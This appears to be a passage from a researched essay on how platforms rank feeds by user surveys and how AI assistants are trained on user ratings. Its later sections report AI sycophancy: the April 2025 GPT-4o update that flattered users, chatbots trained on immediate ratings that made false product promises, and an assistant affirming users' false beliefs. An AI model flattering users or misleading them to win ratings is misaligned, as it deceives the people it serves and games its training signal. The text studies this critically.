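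Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted mostly matched their values, but the match was much weaker for posts they replied to, and slightly negative for Democrats. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts in order to argue, the algorithm will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on replies are sparse.

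If it is right, engagement ranking exposes people to opposing views partly because they can't resist answering them. Ranking by stated values instead would spare users many pointless quarrels, but it might also remove one of their main sources of opposing views unless the platform found another way to include them.

### Regret after a session

Regret is also a considered judgement. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people, mostly students, for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. Regret depended much less on how long a session lasted than on whether it ran longer than the person had intended. The apparent effect of duration fell by half once the researchers accounted for this. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using productivity apps, when scrolling had displaced sleep or work.

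A platform that tried to minimise regret would therefore have more reason to help people leave on time than to hide dissent. But it might still hide the water report, because regret about a session is weak evidence about any one item in it. If the report keeps the mother up until one in the morning reading about lead poisoning, she may regret the session but be very glad she saw the post.

Ahmed and colleagues also cite research finding that people tend to regret things they did in the short run, but that regrets about things they failed to do build up over the years. Missing an important post is closer to the second kind, so a survey at the end of the session would record regret about a wasted hour but not about a warning the user never saw.

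### Asking people to think about their feeds first

Some researchers try to get more considered answers by helping people work out what they want. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from reflective preferences, which emerge as people consider their goals and how they want to spend their time. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts detects possible mismatches, such as when someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, and suggests a preference for seeing more of something or avoiding it. It then adds and removes videos to match.

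In a ten-day trial with 15 people, users wanted 49.3% of the videos in the extension's feeds, compared with 20.3% in a version that left them to refine their preferences without prompts. Those who got prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others hardly ever did.

Interviews can have a similar effect. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds built from an interview about what people wanted contained about a quarter less content they disliked, and over 10% more content they approved of, than the baseline. The interview also seems to have made participants more demanding, probably because they had to state what they did and didn't want.

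That side effect is a reason for caution, because more reflection may lead people to exclude more, and a rule such as "no local crime" or "no politics" will catch posts that the person who wrote it never had in mind. Both systems made the feed match people's expressed wishes more closely, but neither trial measured whether following those wishes hid anything people would have been sorry to miss.

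### Three kinds of endorsement question

"Do you want to see posts like this?" is about a whole category of future posts, while "Was it worth your time?" is about one item the user has already seen. The mother could easily answer no to the first question about the water report, since nobody wants more reports of lead in their child's school, and yes to the second. A system trained on her first answer might then hide a follow-up report that the new filters have failed.

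Neither question tells her what the system left out, as the disclosure test for gaming would.

| Question | What the person has seen | Evidence on hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to see this post, or posts like it? | The post | Tested in both audits, with opposite results for race or religion and for politics |
| Was it worth your time? | The post | Platforms use it, but neither audit asked it |
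| Do you regret this session? | The session | Ahmed and colleagues measured regret without changing anyone's feed |
| Should the system have hidden this from you? | The post, and the fact that the system hid it | Not tested in any of these studies |

The Twitter audit came closest to testing the last question. Twitter's ranking had left most of the chronological posts out of its first ten. Participants said they wanted to see posts like the ones they were shown for 63% of the chronological set and 65% of Twitter's own picks, so they wanted the posts Twitter left out nearly as often as those it chose. But the researchers didn't tell participants which posts Twitter had left out, and Twitter had been ranking by engagement, not by mood or endorsement.

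A follow-up could show people all the posts that a feed built from their answers would leave out, and ask whether they accept the result. They might reject it even though it follows from their own answers. The mayor's supporter could reject 30 critical posts one at a time, each for being tiresome or unfair, and still object when he learns that his feed would no longer include any criticism of the mayor.

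## What platforms learned from ranking by user surveys

The audits of Twitter and Facebook compared people's survey answers with feeds that the companies had ranked by other measures. Facebook and YouTube have also used survey answers to rank feeds for billions of people, and X claims a similar aim. The companies' announcements are reliable on dates and on what they wanted the public to know, but rarely include numbers. Internal documents do include numbers, but outsiders see only the leaked ones. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set to the US Congress in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of them in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Journalists also report employees' accounts, often anonymous, of why executives made their decisions, but outsiders can't check most of these accounts.

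### "Worth your time" from 2019 to 2021

In May 2019, Facebook began ranking links by people's predicted answers to "worth your time" surveys, and it added photos and videos that August, according to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019). Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends and to say how much they cared about particular pages and groups.

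In July 2020 the company started using survey answers, combined with records of which posts people hid or reported, to predict what each person was unlikely to want. Sethuraman and colleagues wrote that people would see less content they might find inappropriate or that wasn't to their taste, even though it broke no rules.

That year, Facebook tested adding predicted "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts. People saw 12% less misinformation during the 15-day test, according to a leaked document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the change also reduced views of accurate but unwelcome news.

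In April 2021 Gupta announced that Facebook would add survey questions about which posts people found inspirational, such as a photo of a national park that makes someone want to go outdoors, and rank posts like these higher. It would also ask which topics people wanted to see less of and act on their "collective feedback". It is unclear from that phrase whether one person's interest in politics would count for less if most other people had lost interest. By September, Facebook had given all users a more prominent X for hiding posts.

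Clicks on that X later went into a model that predicted how likely each person was to dislike a post. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues describe, using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and answers that a post helped people understand political issues by 3.9%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. So hiding disliked posts can improve people's considered judgements of their feed, including whether it helps them understand politics.

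But those judgements covered only the posts that were left. Suppose a user would call 50 of the 100 political posts in her feed worthwhile. The system hides 20 that she is likely to dislike, including 5 she would have found worthwhile. She now approves of 45 out of 80, so her score rises from 50% to 56% although she has lost 5 posts she would have valued. This kind of score rises whenever the user would rate the hidden posts lower, on average, than the rest, even if they include the report of lead in her son's school.

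### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook also asked users about other people's interests, by having them rate particular posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". It found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe what happened next in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based partly on a summary on the company's internal network.

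The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted them. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often, a measure executives watched closely. According to the summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

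The fall in visits doesn't show that users lost something they valued, because usage figures alone can't reveal whether people value posts or are merely hooked by them.

Asking whether a post is good or bad for the world has an advantage over Facebook's other survey questions, because users can take harm to other people into account. A man who enjoys a false rumour about his neighbours can still admit that it is bad for the world. But he can also sincerely say the same of an accusation against a mayor he likes. Users' answers depend on what they already believe about the world, so a minority's accurate complaint may score no better on this question than on whether a post is "worth your time".

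Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the survey question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. If a team picks its question that way, the survey gives less independent support for the demotion than it seems to.

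### Facebook turns politics down

According to Social Media Today, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported on an earnings call three weeks after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol that people didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience. Politics and fighting are separate complaints, since someone who is tired of relatives insulting each other may still want to know what the city council decided.

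The company changed its treatment of political posts several times over the next four years.

| Date | Change | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Showed fewer political posts to a small share of users in four countries | Company |
| August 2021 | Gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to predicted negative feedback | Company |
| Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Demoted "sensitive" topics as much as possible | Internal documents and insiders |
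| July 2022 | Reduced the emphasis on comments and shares for political posts worldwide | Company |
| April 2023 | Moved further towards survey-based predictions for political posts | Company |
| Early 2024 | Limited recommendations of political posts | Company |
| January 2025 | Began to restore political recommendations | Company |

Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, exempted official government agencies and health authorities, such as the World Health Organization, from the first tests, presumably to protect public information. But the system could then have demoted a newspaper report that a city's water was unsafe without demoting the water department's assurance that it was safe.

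By August 2021 Facebook had surveyed users in the tests and reported "positive results", without publishing the questions or the numbers. It expanded the tests to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland, and warned publishers that their traffic might fall. Nobody outside Facebook knew exactly which posts were affected. CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021) asked whether "political" would include climate change or abortion, and Owen (2021) pointed out that Facebook never reveals its definition of the term.

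In May 2022 Stepanov and Gupta added that people in the tests had said they saw less of the content they did not find valuable. The company treated this as a reason to expand, but almost any large cut would produce the same answer. Suppose a woman usually sees 30 political posts a week and values half of them. If the system hides two-thirds at random, she sees 5 posts of each kind instead of 15. She can truthfully report seeing less of what she doesn't value, but that answer doesn't show that she also lost 10 posts she did value.

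### Demoting sensitive topics as far as possible

The public log leaves out the harshest version, which The Wall Street Journal described in January 2023 from internal documents and people familiar with the decisions. Election Law Blog reproduces the opening of the report. Facebook first favoured political and health posts that users considered worth their time over ones that merely provoked them. In late 2021, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, Zuckerberg and the board chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible.

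Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and the Journal reported that users didn't like the change. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* reports that CNN and Fox News lost 40% to 60% of their views, and that Facebook tested the demotion in the United States and Canada before Zuckerberg ended it in June 2022.

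The Examiner also reports that less trusted outlets gained engagement outright. The Journal reports only that trusted outlets lost more, but even that would change the mix of news people view. Suppose trusted outlets start with 60 of every 100 news views and lose half, while the others start with 40 and lose a fifth. The less trusted outlets then have 32 of the remaining 62 views, so their share rises from 40% to 52% even though they have fewer views.

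An internal Facebook presentation, quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, had warned that broadly suppressing civic content would reduce bad experiences but would probably also affect posts that users wanted. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but the divisiveness and misinformation in it bothered them.

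The presentation's forecast describes how a survey of bad experiences can mislead a company. Facebook might have counted the demotion as a success if it had measured only how many unpleasant things people recalled seeing. It learned otherwise because it also looked at satisfaction, complaints and donations.

This is the most direct evidence that hiding a whole subject can fail to raise satisfaction, but it is weak. The published accounts don't include the satisfaction question, the size of the fall or its margin of error. Users may have minded losing the news or being left with a worse mixture of content. Most of the numbers also reached the public through journalists, who chose what to quote. Meta (formerly Facebook) didn't dispute the outline in a statement printed by The Washington Times (2023). Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, described a series of tests that ended with less politics and,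 for users, "the experiences they want".

People may have reacted only because the demotion was so blunt. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, most participants noticed nothing when a browser extension moved hostile posts down their feeds. Someone who follows CNN and stops seeing it is much more likely to notice, so π in the model of how scores change was probably higher on Facebook. A system that hid only the CNN stories each person would dislike might never have caused the dissatisfaction. The episode is therefore evidence against hiding entire subjects, but much weaker evidence about hiding individual posts that a model has chosen well.

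Muting political content didn't improve Facebook's reputation either. The share of American users who thought the site had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60% throughout.

Facebook then returned to something like its earlier approach, ranking sensitive posts by what users said they valued instead of suppressing them indiscriminately. By then, politics made up less than 3% of views, compared with 6% around the 2020 election, according to documents that Social Media Today quotes. Some of the drop was probably because the election was over, but the gentler policy still didn't bring political content back to its earlier level.

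### Political posts return

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would phase political content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports that the company had been reducing this content since 2021 because users wanted less of it. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, said in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that many people had made it clear they wanted political content, and that it had proved impractical to draw a line around what was political.

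Meta published no survey figures for either claim about what users wanted. Opinion may have changed in four years, or the complaints may have come from different people. The announcement was also part of a wider overhaul of content moderation, so user demand was probably not the only reason for it.

The change also reached Facebook's settings. When Meta introduced a control for political content there in September 2024, switching from the default could increase how much a person saw, but by May 2025 it reduced the amount. Defaults strongly affect which setting people end up with. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document from a court case that describes a control for hiding like counts on posts. When people had to switch it on, 0.72% did, while 35% left it on when it was on by default, and a company could report either figure as the users' choice.

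In *Our Approach to Political Content*, last revised in September 2025, Meta commits to treating politics more like other subjects and using both direct and indirect signals of what people value. It is less clear how much surveys affect ranking in the main feed. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Meta promises to put the most valuable posts first, but the predictions it describes are mostly about behaviour, such as scrolling past a post or clicking a link. Meta lists only some of the predictions it uses, so surveys may still affect the ranking.

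Surveys clearly affect Reels, Facebook's short videos. In January 2026 Meta reported a test, with over 10 million users, of a model that predicts whether a video matches a person's interests. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also says the model showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, which is some evidence that ranking by surveys doesn't always favour the majority's taste.

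Meta's model identified 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4% under the previous rules, but still missed about a third. A video can also match someone's interests without telling them anything they would rather not hear. Meta's results don't show what happened to unwelcome videos. The company's plans for the model include making recommendations more diverse.

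### YouTube's satisfied viewers

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube measures satisfaction partly with viewer surveys. An early version tried to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Arab News reported concerns at the time that this could trap people among misinformation and opinions like their own.

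YouTube accepts part of that criticism. Cristos Goodrow, who built much of the system, wrote in 2021 that someone might be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still didn't want to recommend them. For news and similar subjects, human evaluators assess a video's accuracy and its makers' expertise and reputation. Their judgements train a model that can override clicks, watch time and surveys. Goodrow has also said that satisfaction is the most important thing "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021).

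Having outside evaluators judge accuracy can protect accurate reports that upset viewers, which surveys can't do. Viewers may give a well-sourced report about their own town's water one star because it frightened them, but the evaluators can still rate it highly. This offers less protection to unpopular claims that no reputable source has confirmed yet, and many true accusations start as claims of this kind.

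Goodrow also used surveys to defend demoting borderline videos, arguing that most viewers don't want them, many find them upsetting, and they satisfy only a very small portion of the audience. The same would be true of an accurate film about a massacre that most of the country prefers to forget. The reason to demote flat-earth videos is that they are false, and the survey results add little to that case.

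Valued watch time is biased towards longer videos because it counts minutes. Suppose the mother gives five stars to a two-minute report about the lead in the school's water and four stars to a 20-minute comedy. The comedy contributes ten times as much valued watch time. Warnings usually take less time to watch than entertainment, so a system that maximised this total would tend to show the entertainment, even to a viewer who rated the warning higher. YouTube combines many signals and doesn't publish their weights, so the size of this effect is unknown.

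YouTube still used satisfaction surveys in its ranking system in 2025. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do. He described the goal of the home page as finding "the best content that is going to make Rene happy today". Happiness today is closer to mood than to a considered judgement, although he was speaking informally and viewers still answer the survey with a star rating.

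### X and unregretted seconds

In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that its goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds". He added that too much negativity was increasing the time people spent but not their unregretted time, according to posts reproduced by Social Media Today.

This target gives X no reason to drive people away, unlike the target of minimising regret that Kleinberg and colleagues warned against. But regretted time doesn't count against the total, so forty good minutes followed by twenty wasted ones score the same as forty good minutes alone. The total also gives little weight to a short warning, as valued watch time does.

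The small study by Ahmed and colleagues linked regret more closely to staying longer than planned than to negativity, which Musk treats as the source of regret. A cheerful feed can keep people longer than they planned as easily as a gloomy one. If X used negativity as a stand-in for regret, it would hide the water report along with the quarrels.

Nobody outside X can confirm that it ranks this way. Bekavac and Mayer (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026) traced posts backwards through the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 points where the code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

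X published different code in January 2026, and in May added a version that outsiders can run from end to end. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Predicting whether somebody will reply to a post doesn't establish whether she will be glad she replied.

Musk's later statements suggest that X has not met the goal or has moved away from it. In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that X felt more aggressive than ever, and Musk replied that it needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). In October Musk announced one model that better predicts how long people will look at a post and another that finds posts they read to the end. He also shared a chart of daily user active seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed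 X's algorithm*, but the measure no longer included the word "unregretted".

### Who answers the surveys

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used surveys about individual items to help rank content. Cunningham and colleagues see an advantage in surveying users at random, because a small number of very active users produce most of the likes and only a few percent of people ever use the controls. Random surveys are also harder for an organised group to manipulate.

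But inviting users at random doesn't make those who answer a random sample. Suppose 1,000 parents see the report about the school's water and then a survey. Of these, 700 are glad they saw the report, but most of them close the app to ring the school, and only 1% answer. The other 300 resent the bad news, and 5% of them answer. The platform receives 7 favourable answers and 15 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 32% of viewers were glad they saw the report, when 70% were.

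Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this problem by giving more weight to answers from people whose age, region, activity and time on the platform suggest they seldom respond. They also ask about videos that people skipped, so the answers don't come only from enthusiasts. This correction works when people who don't respond would have given similar answers to comparable people who do. It wouldn't help with the parents, since two mothers of the same age and habits can differ in whether they went to ring the school.

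Platforms then have to use the answers to predict how people would respond to everything else. Several at the workshop found that the same prediction model could work differently on cats and on politics, and thought they might have to collect extra answers for the subjects it handled badly. Wording also changes the results, since people respond quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

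Companies also choose among surveys by how well the answers predict whether users will come back. Around the start of 2025, Meta's researchers collected 76,263 answers to the "worth your time" question, 58,872 about interests and 63,708 about whether people would return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They preferred the question about returning because it best predicted who opened the app the next day. Its answers correlated with "worth your time" at 0.63, so the two often agree. They would disagree about the news of the school's water, which was worth knowing but wouldn't make people want more posts like it.

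### Why life satisfaction stays out of the ranking

No public statement, leaked document or released code examined here shows a platform ranking posts by predicted life satisfaction. Companies have used broad well-being questions to evaluate changes, and mostly found no effect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate a major change that favoured interaction with friends and family. General well-being didn't differ between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. If half of those surveyed were in each group, the survey could reliably have detected an effect as small as about 0.018 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm to the average user was probably very small.

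Satisfaction with the platform is nearly as hard to change. The same change increased the number of people giving the top satisfaction rating by only 0.5%, and a later Facebook document described measures like this as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move well-being, life satisfaction and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on people's lives, partly because these experiments change what some users see but not what publishers produce.

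These averages may also hide harm to a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos. The workshop's participants disagreed about how common such differences are.

Longer tests sometimes reverse the first result. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. These users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, the companies measured how hiding junk affected usage. Detecting the opposite pattern, where hiding accurate bad news looks good at first and does harm later, would require a test at least as long, and neither company has published one.

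One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to raise teenagers' general well-being. Instagram had a similar result when it hid the number of likes, which cut reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% and left well-being unchanged. Another platform recommended surveys about the last session as a compromise, since they respond to changes that don't show up in life satisfaction. Part of that response is mechanical, because if a survey asks whether people have seen nudity, a company can improve the answers by demoting whatever its software labels as nudity. The same method works on a question about upsetting news.

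## Ratings of AI assistants that leave out unwelcome content

AI companies also collect users' ratings and tune their systems to raise them. An assistant has no feed, but it can answer almost any question in many ways, and ratings influence which answer it gives. Suppose the mother asks an assistant whether to send her daughter to the same school as her son. One answer praises the teachers and the sports hall. Another does the same and adds that tests found lead in the water. If users tend to rate the first kind of answer higher, training will favour it.

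### How a rating changes later answers

Developers train a language model first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

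Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward when training the assistant, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*. Platforms predict survey answers in much the same way. Developers now also use training data based on written principles, but human ratings are still central. Most people rate an answer immediately, before checking it or acting on it.

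### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

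The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects.

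Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Thumbs ratings had helped both to train the model and to approve it, so the approval test was poorly suited to catching a fault in the ratings.

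In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another chatbot, whose engineers decided against training directly on thumbs ratings. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups preferred wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. An assistant may discover through a clarifying question that it has something unwelcome to say. Someone who wants a painkiller may be irritated when the assistant asks what other medicines he takes, but he may still need to hear that two of them are dangerous together.

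### Answers that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people rate AI answers that approve of what they did. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had told the AI to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

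| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Users therefore gave higher ratings to answers that tended to leave out something they might not have wanted to hear. They described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many didn't notice the slant.

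The critical AI had instructions to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some participants may have marked it down for its harshness and not for bringing up the other side. Some may also have been in the right in their own conflicts, which would have given them less reason to apologise. Participants rated the AI before learning, at the end of the study, that the researchers had chosen its stance. A second rating after they learned this would have come close to the disclosure test.

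In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering AI consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral AI did. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD.

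The users spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that their social satisfaction fell partly because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. They didn't rate the AI lower after three weeks of use, so a developer who watched only the session ratings would have missed the problem. The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and the result needs repeating.

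### Ratings before and after the outcome

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by collecting ratings after the rater had seen a simulated outcome.

The researchers' main test used an online shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask a chatbot because the shop's list doesn't show that feature. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the chat, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. During training, a language model generated the ratings in place of human raters.

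The two ratings estimate the same thing from different information:

- Immediate rating: how useful the advice will be, given what the chatbot has led the customer to believe
- Hindsight rating: how useful the advice turns out to be, in a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed

A false promise of 8K resolution raises the first rating but not the second. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot can't bias the errors in its favor by changing what it says.

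Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished chatbots. They scored usefulness as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the chosen product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
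| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they saw what they had bought. With satisfaction converted to the same −1 to 1 scale as usefulness, the first chatbot scored 0.37 for satisfaction before the outcome and −0.16 for usefulness, while the second scored 0.35 and 0.43. Satisfaction therefore overstated usefulness only for the first chatbot. People's immediate ratings of that chatbot had no significant correlation with how useful it had been to them.

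This is good evidence that a delayed rating can expose a misleading answer when the buyer learns the truth from the product. An omission may be harder to expose. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone who left because the chatbot failed to mention a suitable television never found out. In simulations where the researchers gave the rater all the facts, satisfaction and usefulness rose together, but real users rarely get all the facts. The mother's daughter could attend the school for a year without visible harm, and the mother might still rate the answer about the teachers and the sports hall as excellent.

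### Users who acted on what the assistant told them

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that they could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. Most commonly, this was because Claude agreed with something the user already believed without questioning it. Claude rarely invented false claims outright.

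To study ratings, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Conversation | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |

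The second group includes people who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Some told Claude "it wasn't me". These cases are limited evidence that people change their minds once they have acted, because the researchers often identified them by the user's expressions of regret, so a low rating is partly built into the definition. Somebody who regretted a message but never came back to say so wouldn't count. The researchers also compared different conversations, not two ratings by the same person.

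The third group, users who had taken on false beliefs, is more informative. Anthropic says that they appeared to act on those beliefs and continued to rate the conversations favourably. If an assistant agrees with a man's false belief that his colleagues are plotting against him and he resigns, he may thank it. Asking him a month later wouldn't help unless something had changed his mind by then. In the model of how scores change, waiting doesn't by itself raise π, the chance that the user finds out.

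Users chose whether to leave ratings, so very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented. A developer doesn't have to copy the bias in raw thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

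### A proposal to ask weeks later

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. Those who agreed to follow-up would answer questions days or weeks later. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant and then, if the answers proved valid, to train it.

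The proposal includes the Satisfaction With Life Scale, but only for evaluating whole studies, alongside questions about the particular decision or behaviour. That restriction is sensible, because a life satisfaction scale is almost useless for detecting the effect of one missing piece of advice. Suppose one version of an assistant leaves out a warning that matters to 1 in 50 of the people who ask a certain question, and the people it matters to end up 0.5 SD less satisfied with life. The average among everyone who asked falls by 0.01 SD. By the rule n = 16/d², each group would need 160,000 people who had asked that question to detect the drop. If only one user in a thousand asks it, each group would need 160 million users.

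A direct question works much better, such as "Was there something important that the assistant should have told you?" If every harmed user said yes and nobody else did, about 400 people per group would be enough. If only a tenth of the harmed users had found out about the warning, the company would need about 4,000 per group, and if none had, no sample would be large enough.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,302 people in Britain. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to it casually. The follow-up came two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. If a 20-minute conversation giving advice has no detectable effect on well-being,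 leaving out one sentence is very unlikely to have one.

Broad measures are more likely to detect the effects of a habit that lasts for months. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking whether somebody is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer the first time, but weeks of such answers can stop the user from facing the truth. No rating of a single answer would reveal the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found a fall in social satisfaction after three weeks, which suggests that a trial with several hundred people per group can detect some effects of this kind, at least on a question about one area of life.

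Critics could object that follow-ups are noisy, biased and bad for privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little data as possible from people who agree to it, and that the engagement measures companies use now also shape people's lives, without anyone checking how. The second point is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that follow-up answers would be accurate enough to train on.

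### Who would answer the follow-up

Long-term follow-up surveys lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Only 439, or 37%, completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers were right to keep the 108 in the analysis. A company that sent its follow-up through the app would miss most people who had left, including any who left because the assistant had served them badly. The researchers also corrected statistically for who had dropped out, but with 63% missing, the results depend heavily on that correction.

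An optional mode that challenges users adds another kind of selection. People who choose it have already said they can put up with unwelcome answers, and they may be more grateful for them later. Their follow-ups could help improve that mode, but they wouldn't show what the mayor's supporter, who kept the default setting, would think about never hearing the accusation.

### Delayed ratings in late 2026

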